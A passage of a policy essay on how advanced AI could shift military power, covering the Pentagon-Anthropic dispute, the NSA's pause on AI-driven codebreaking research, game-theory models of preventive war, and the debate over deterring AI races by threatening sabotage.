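The same memorandum directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic wouldn't accept such terms. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and it wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

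Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and the courts disagreed. In August 2026 a California judge called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. Fourteen months after signing the contract, the Pentagon and one of the country's leading AI laboratories were still in a legal dispute over what it could cover.

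This is an odd result for a department that wants every new model within 30 days. The practical effect depends on how good the other suppliers are. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention the Pentagon's plan to put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks, so it had alternatives. But laboratories reach the same ability at different times. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a model that always succeeded came four months after one that never did. A government that had quarrelled with the first company to reach an ability might have to wait about that long for another company to match it.

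In a war, the government would probably take what it needed. The Modern War Institute essay cites the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the government could use to compel AI companies to help, and Abraham Lincoln's takeover of the telegraph network during the Civil War. Delay from a quarrel like this is also more likely in the United States. If China were the leader, its companies would find it much harder to hold up the armed forces in court.

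### The codebreaking discoveries

Cryptography provided a better test of the US government's speed. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. This is close to what worried Pruet and colleagues, a breakthrough made out of sight in a datacentre.

The government heard about it fairly quickly. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects America's, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies hadn't broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because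 intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, writes that Anthropic stopped in October and Google and OpenAI in November, but also says the order to stop came around the start of December. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also defended this kind of research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to fix it.

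Even with the dates in doubt, the government clearly acted within months, in secret and without a new law. On 2 December it publicly urged everyone to move to newer encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". In October President Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). So the United States already has a small group that can make decisions about advanced AI quickly and in secret, as a fast A would need.

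But this group acted quickly to slow the research down. Some experts quoted by Wheatley think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If Anthropic really did stop for two months while Chinese researchers carried on, it gave up two-thirds of a 90-day lead in this field, or a little under a third of the seven-month lead that Pimpale estimates. Anthropic's researchers were reportedly very frustrated.

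The next step could cause a longer delay. The NSA is considering a rule that researchers at private companies must get security clearances before they continue their work, and it wants the first look at any new codebreaking discovery. Foreign employees would probably have to stop, even on work they had started themselves. If clearing the others took eight months or more, as it can for a new Pentagon recruit, the delay would exceed a seven-month lead. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

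The public warning also ended the secret. American banks and companies use the same encryption as everyone else, and the government couldn't tell them to replace it without also alerting Russia and China. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, and a foreign ministry that read the same announcement could try to do the same. N for this discovery was a few months at most, because the leader chose to issue the warning. Foreign messages the NSA had already recorded would still be exposed if anyone breaks the encryption.

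The government might keep the next discovery secret. Soghoian also complained that nobody outside the NSA can tell whether its defenders or its spies are making the decisions, and the spies would have had good reasons to say nothing. If a discovery threatened only foreign systems, the government wouldn't have to warn its own public, and the small, secretive group that acted quickly in 2026 could hide the discovery from its rival for much longer.

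### How many months is A?

No single figure fits, because A depends so much on what the government is approving. These are rough guesses from the cases above.

| What the government has to approve | Likely A | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use against an enemy it is already fighting, which can't retaliate in kind | Weeks | Hiroshima followed the first test by three weeks |
| Secret codebreaking or intelligence analysis | Weeks to months | Few people need to know, and failure costs little |
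| Public pressure on a rival, backed by a new missile shield | Months, mostly during construction | Nobody has to order an attack |
| A surprise disarming strike on a nuclear-armed rival | At least a year, possibly never | The president needs near certainty about something nobody can rehearse |

The president could make the threat in the third row with much less confidence than a strike would require. But the threat works only if it convinces the rival's leaders, who can also see that nobody has tested the shield against a real attack. Winter-Levy notes that even a thousandfold economic advantage has given the United States and South Korea little power to coerce North Korea.

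A year spent authorising a strike would change the earlier estimates considerably. Not counting authorisation, the fast leader's capability was ready at month 54, and the rival's new silos arrived between months 63 and 87. A year of authorisation would delay the leader until month 66, when the quickest silos are already in place. If the president takes two years, the leader isn't ready until month 78. Even a rival that had spent almost four years doubting its own intelligence, as Soviet leaders did, would have decoys and dispersal in place only about two months later.

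In a software-only case, authorisation (A) could easily be the longest step. Suppose research, testing and deployment take five months altogether and authorisation takes a year, so the leader needs 17 months in total. Making all the technical work instant would cut that total to 12 months. A president willing to decide in one month would instead cut it from 17 months to six.

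## Would a rival that expects to be outrun wait?

Even if a president could approve a strike in a month, the rival would have been reading forecasts for years. The discussion so far has assumed that the rival reacts only to something the leading country has already started. But if the rival's analysts conclude that the leading country will soon be able to disarm theirs, their government might prefer to attack while it can still retaliate. That would be a preventive war, one begun to stop another country from becoming much stronger later. The rival's belief that a decisive capability was coming could therefore cause a war even if the capability never existed.

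### Why the two sides can't just make a deal

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but one will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

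The commitment problem is the more worrying of the two. The leading state might sincerely promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, but it can't bind the government that will be in office once that state has the power to take whatever it likes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such a promise by the United States would not reassure Russia.

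Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large and fast a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. Two states divide a flow of benefits each year, and either can go to war at any time. The winner takes everything from then on, but the war permanently destroys a fraction of it. Once the leader is stronger, it will never accept less than it could get by fighting, which limits what it can credibly offer today. War follows if

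δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the leader and the rival can each expect to get by fighting, and B is the value of all present and future benefits. The discount factor δ is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose the benefits are worth 100 a year and δ is 0.9. The whole future is worth 1,000 (100 + 90 + 81 and so on). War would destroy a fifth of that, so peace saves 200. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 800, so each can expect 400 from fighting today. In the fast case, the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 90 percent within a year. In the slow case, the same rise takes ten years, at four percentage points a year.

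| | Fast shift | Slow shift |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning next year | 90 percent | 54 percent |
| What the leader could get by fighting next year, valued today | 648 | 389 |
| Left side of the condition (shift in power) | 248 | −11 |
| Right side (what peace saves) | 200 | 200 |
| Most the rival can get from a deal | 352 | 600 |
| What the rival can get by attacking today | 400 | 400 |
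| Result | Rival attacks | Both prefer a deal |

In the fast case, the rival gets only 352 if it waits, even if the leader hands over everything in the first year. War is worth 400 to each state, so the rival does better by attacking. Both would prefer a permanent even split, worth 500 to each, but the leader can't credibly promise one because it could get far more by breaking the promise the next year.

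For very patient states and a single sudden shift, Powell's condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make starting one worthwhile. If it destroys half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than half of almost anything worth having, so in this model no shift in power could make starting one worthwhile. The model leaves out the case of a government that expects the leader to destroy it anyway and so has less to lose.

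A less destructive attack is much easier to justify. If it destroyed only 5 percent, a rise of a little over five points would be enough. In the model, a nuclear-armed rival therefore has little reason to start an all-out war but a strong reason to consider sabotage, if the sabotage would work and the leader wouldn't escalate.

Powell also applies this reasoning to the advantage of striking first. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being attacked first lowers it by f, very patient states will fight when 2f(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth (d = 0.2), f needs to be only slightly more than 12.5 percentage points. A half-finished system for finding launchers might create that advantage well before the leader could rely on the system for a disarming strike.

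The rival might also attack because it can't afford to keep defending itself. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". In the example, an even split gives the rival 50 a year. If it has to spend 15 of that on defence forever, it keeps 35, which is less than the average of 40 it could expect from war. If AI makes the leader's weapons much cheaper than the rival's countermeasures, as Pimpale argues it could, the rival would therefore have more reason to start a preventive war.

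### What difference does time make?

In their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues describe a similar choice between two nations. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other nation, which is permanently behind, can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker nation loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting might leave the weaker nation worse off than attacking.

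The paper says that game theory can formalize this reasoning, but it cites only a general review and doesn't give a model. Powell's condition supplies most of what is missing. The gradual case corresponds to the slow shift in the table and the abrupt case to the fast one. Public evidence doesn't yet show which case is closer to the truth, since the recent acceleration could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain.

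Pruet and colleagues add that a nation is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. In the example, suppose the rival expects its decoys and dispersed launchers to hold the leader's chance of winning at 70 percent instead of 90. Fighting next year would then be worth 504 to the leader today, which leaves up to 496 for the rival. That is more than the 400 the rival would get by attacking, so it waits. Cheap defences can therefore keep the rival, as well as the leader, from starting a war.

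A rival only has to believe that its defences will work to stay calm. If it were wrong, it would stay calm until the leader outran it. Pruet and colleagues suspect that something like this is already happening, because uncertainty about AI has kept governments from acting and may have produced "a period of false stability".

They also describe a case between the two, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as hacking. This could be especially unstable. A rival that is behind in AI would probably find it harder each year to break into the leader's laboratories, because the leader's AI would be finding and fixing the weaknesses. If sabotage is going to become impossible, the rival has a reason to try it early, even if it isn't sure it needs to.

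### Can a threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this temptation into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state would make clear that it would sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, so each would avoid starting one.

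MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a response that would escalate in steps, from cyberattacks and tampering with models up to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. According to the paper, such a regime may emerge by default. In Powell's terms, the threat is supposed to keep Δ small, so that nobody has a reason to fight.

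One objection is that nobody knows where the line is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which would seem worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research is a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, and give the example of cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive one with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

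The comparison with cyberattacks is good, but the proposed line is less clear than it sounds. Laboratories are gradually handing research over to AI, and even their own staff disagree about how much AI speeds up their work. A foreign government would have to work out whether people still did 5 percent of the research or none.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. The US government learned about the codebreaking discoveries of 2026 because American companies reported them, and China can't count on those companies to inform it too.

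Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They expect spies to watch rival laboratories in any case, and they recommend inspections and ways to verify where chips are. They also think that fully autonomous research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. But if the rival took 18 months to notice, as in the first section's invented example, research that took only months would finish before the rival responded.

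Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than sabotaging an American laboratory. They might also doubt that sabotage would work, because a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

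Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they can't easily be put underground. They add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. On escalation, they expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as they understand the danger. The taboo against attacking data centres has already weakened, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But an attack on a leading laboratory in the United States or China would be far more provocative.

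Hendrycks and Khoja quote a harder objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. If stopping a project leaves the leader as badly off as having a rival wreck it, the threat of sabotage gives the leader no reason to stop. Suppose the leader thinks sabotage has a 30 percent chance of failing. Racing then gives it a 30 percent chance of dominance and otherwise leaves it no worse off than if it had stopped.

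The threat can work only if the leader would lose much less by obeying it than by defying it. A ban on fully autonomous research alone might meet that test, because the leader could keep the rest of its AI industry, but outsiders struggle to see that kind of research. A ban on very large data centres would be much easier to check, but the leader would lose much more by obeying it. Hendrycks and Khoja don't resolve this conflict, though they argue that even a threat that failed to stop the leader would make it spend money on protection and might push it towards less alarming methods.

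Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war to sabotage if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Theft is less dangerous than bombing because it narrows the gap without destroying anything. Better security at American laboratories would protect the American lead but also close off one of the rival's less violent options.

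### What could the leader offer?

The leader could also agree to slow down. In the fast case, it gained 40 points in a year and could credibly leave the rival only 352. If it spread the same gain evenly over three years, it could leave the rival up to 475 by giving it everything for three years (271) and a smaller share after that (204). This is more than the 400 the rival could get by attacking, so a deal becomes possible even though the leader still ends up with its full advantage.

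The leader might refuse a slower deal because it doesn't believe the rival will attack. Suppose the deal is worth 425 to the rival and 575 to the leader. If the leader races, it gets about 698 if nobody attacks and 400 if the rival attacks. Racing is the better choice unless the leader thinks an attack is more than 41 percent likely. Few presidents would put the risk that high for a rival that had never attacked their country.

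The United States might also have political reasons to refuse a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney say that a settlement would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. Critics at home could call it giving in to blackmail. The United States could instead harden its laboratories and promise massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as risky, but not obviously riskier than sabotage threats without clear rules.

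The rival would also doubt a promise to go slowly, because the leader could break it in secret. This is why Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium and want inspections backed by the threat of sabotage. They also suggest negotiating later over how to share AI's benefits. Sharing new medicines or cheap energy would help, but by itself it has the same weakness as the promise of an even split, because a much stronger leader could stop sharing.

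A rival has more reason to trust a promise if it can punish the other side for breaking it. Wildeford and Delaney mention that states could deliberately leave their AI projects open to attack. That would give the rival some protection, but a company that had spent billions of dollars on a data centre would be hard to persuade, and criminals or terrorists might also exploit the vulnerability.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces in the Cold War, so that states have less reason to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience makes sabotage less tempting, but if only the leader's laboratories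 become harder to attack, the rival can rely less on sabotage as a fallback and still faces the same shift in power.

The most practical limits might be on weapons rather than AI. A shield of 100,000 orbital interceptors would take years to build and be visible to satellites, so a rival could verify a ban and would have time to respond if the leader pulled out. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, and the United States withdrew in 2002. This was not an emergency for Russia because an effective shield was still many years away. A ban like this would not limit hacking or better analysis of existing intelligence.

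Limits on computing power are also complicated because chips are a source of strength, so each concession weakens a state's position in the next negotiation. Fearon showed that this needn't cause a war if small concessions produce only small shifts in power, but Powell finds that a large enough shift can. The two sides can trade limits a little at a time if AI's military value rises smoothly with computing power. But if there is a threshold, a state that gives up one chip factory too many may lose everything, and neither side knows where the threshold is.

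Shared dangers might make the leader more willing to agree. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks such as misuse or misaligned AI, when added to a game-theory model of the race, could create conditions for cooperation. A leader that feared losing control of its own AI would gain something from slowing down even if its rival would never attack.

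### Going to war over a forecast

The examples above assume that the rival knows what is coming. A real government would have forecasts that disagree by years and intelligence that might be wrong. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this kind of uncertainty in a 2014 paper, *Known Unknowns*. If a rival could see a military build-up clearly, they argue, the threat of preventive war would deter the build-up. If the rival can't see clearly, it may attack a state that has no build-up under way, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

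Doubt about the forecast makes a destructive war harder to justify. In the fast case, a rival that waits and receives no concessions gets about 302 if the forecast shift happens and 500 if it doesn't. Attacking gives it 400 either way, so it should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than about 50 percent likely. Given how much experts disagree about AI, few governments could be that confident years in advance.

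But doubt about the forecast does much less to deter an attack when fighting would destroy little. If fighting destroyed only 5 percent of the total instead of 20, the rival should attack once it thought the forecast had about an 8 percent chance of being right. This fits Debs and Monteiro's finding that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more often states will launch them against innocent targets. The 8 percent figure assumes the attack secures the rival's position for good. The rival would need much stronger evidence to justify sabotage that only delayed the leader by six months.

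*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that could tempt states to attack over AGI. RAND's summary of the research, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, says that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but that leaders may avoid great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

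### Does publicising the argument make it more dangerous?

Convincing governments that AI could overturn the nuclear balance may also persuade one of them to attack. The newsletter Import AI draws this dilemma from the RAND research, and asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI could become or to say little and hope for the best. Frelinger and Mueller think the expectation of a winner-takes-all race is a serious danger, whether or not the first state to build AGI would win.

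Keeping quiet about the danger probably wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to it as American ones, and Aschenbrenner's essay has been free to read since 2024. A rival that had heard nothing would also have no reason to prepare its defences, so it could discover the danger with little time left and sabotage as its only quick option.

What people publicise can also affect whether a rival waits. Suppose a rival's leaders think the forecast has a 5 percent chance of being right, and alarming essays raise that to 30 percent. In the example, 30 percent is still too low to justify a war but far above the 8 percent at which sabotage becomes attractive. If the same essays convinced them that decoys and dispersal would work, they would have much less reason for war or sabotage. Most writing about decisive advantage takes the more dangerous approach, describing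 the leader's weapons in detail and saying little about the rival's defences.

A rival that takes the forecast seriously can also start preparing before there is anything to notice. In the earlier estimate for a large build-up in space, the rival took 24 months to notice. If it acted on the forecast from the day the leader started, it would avoid that delay. It would have decoys and dispersal in place after nine months and new silos after 39 to 63 months, while even the fast leader would need 54 months for the build-up, not counting authorisation.
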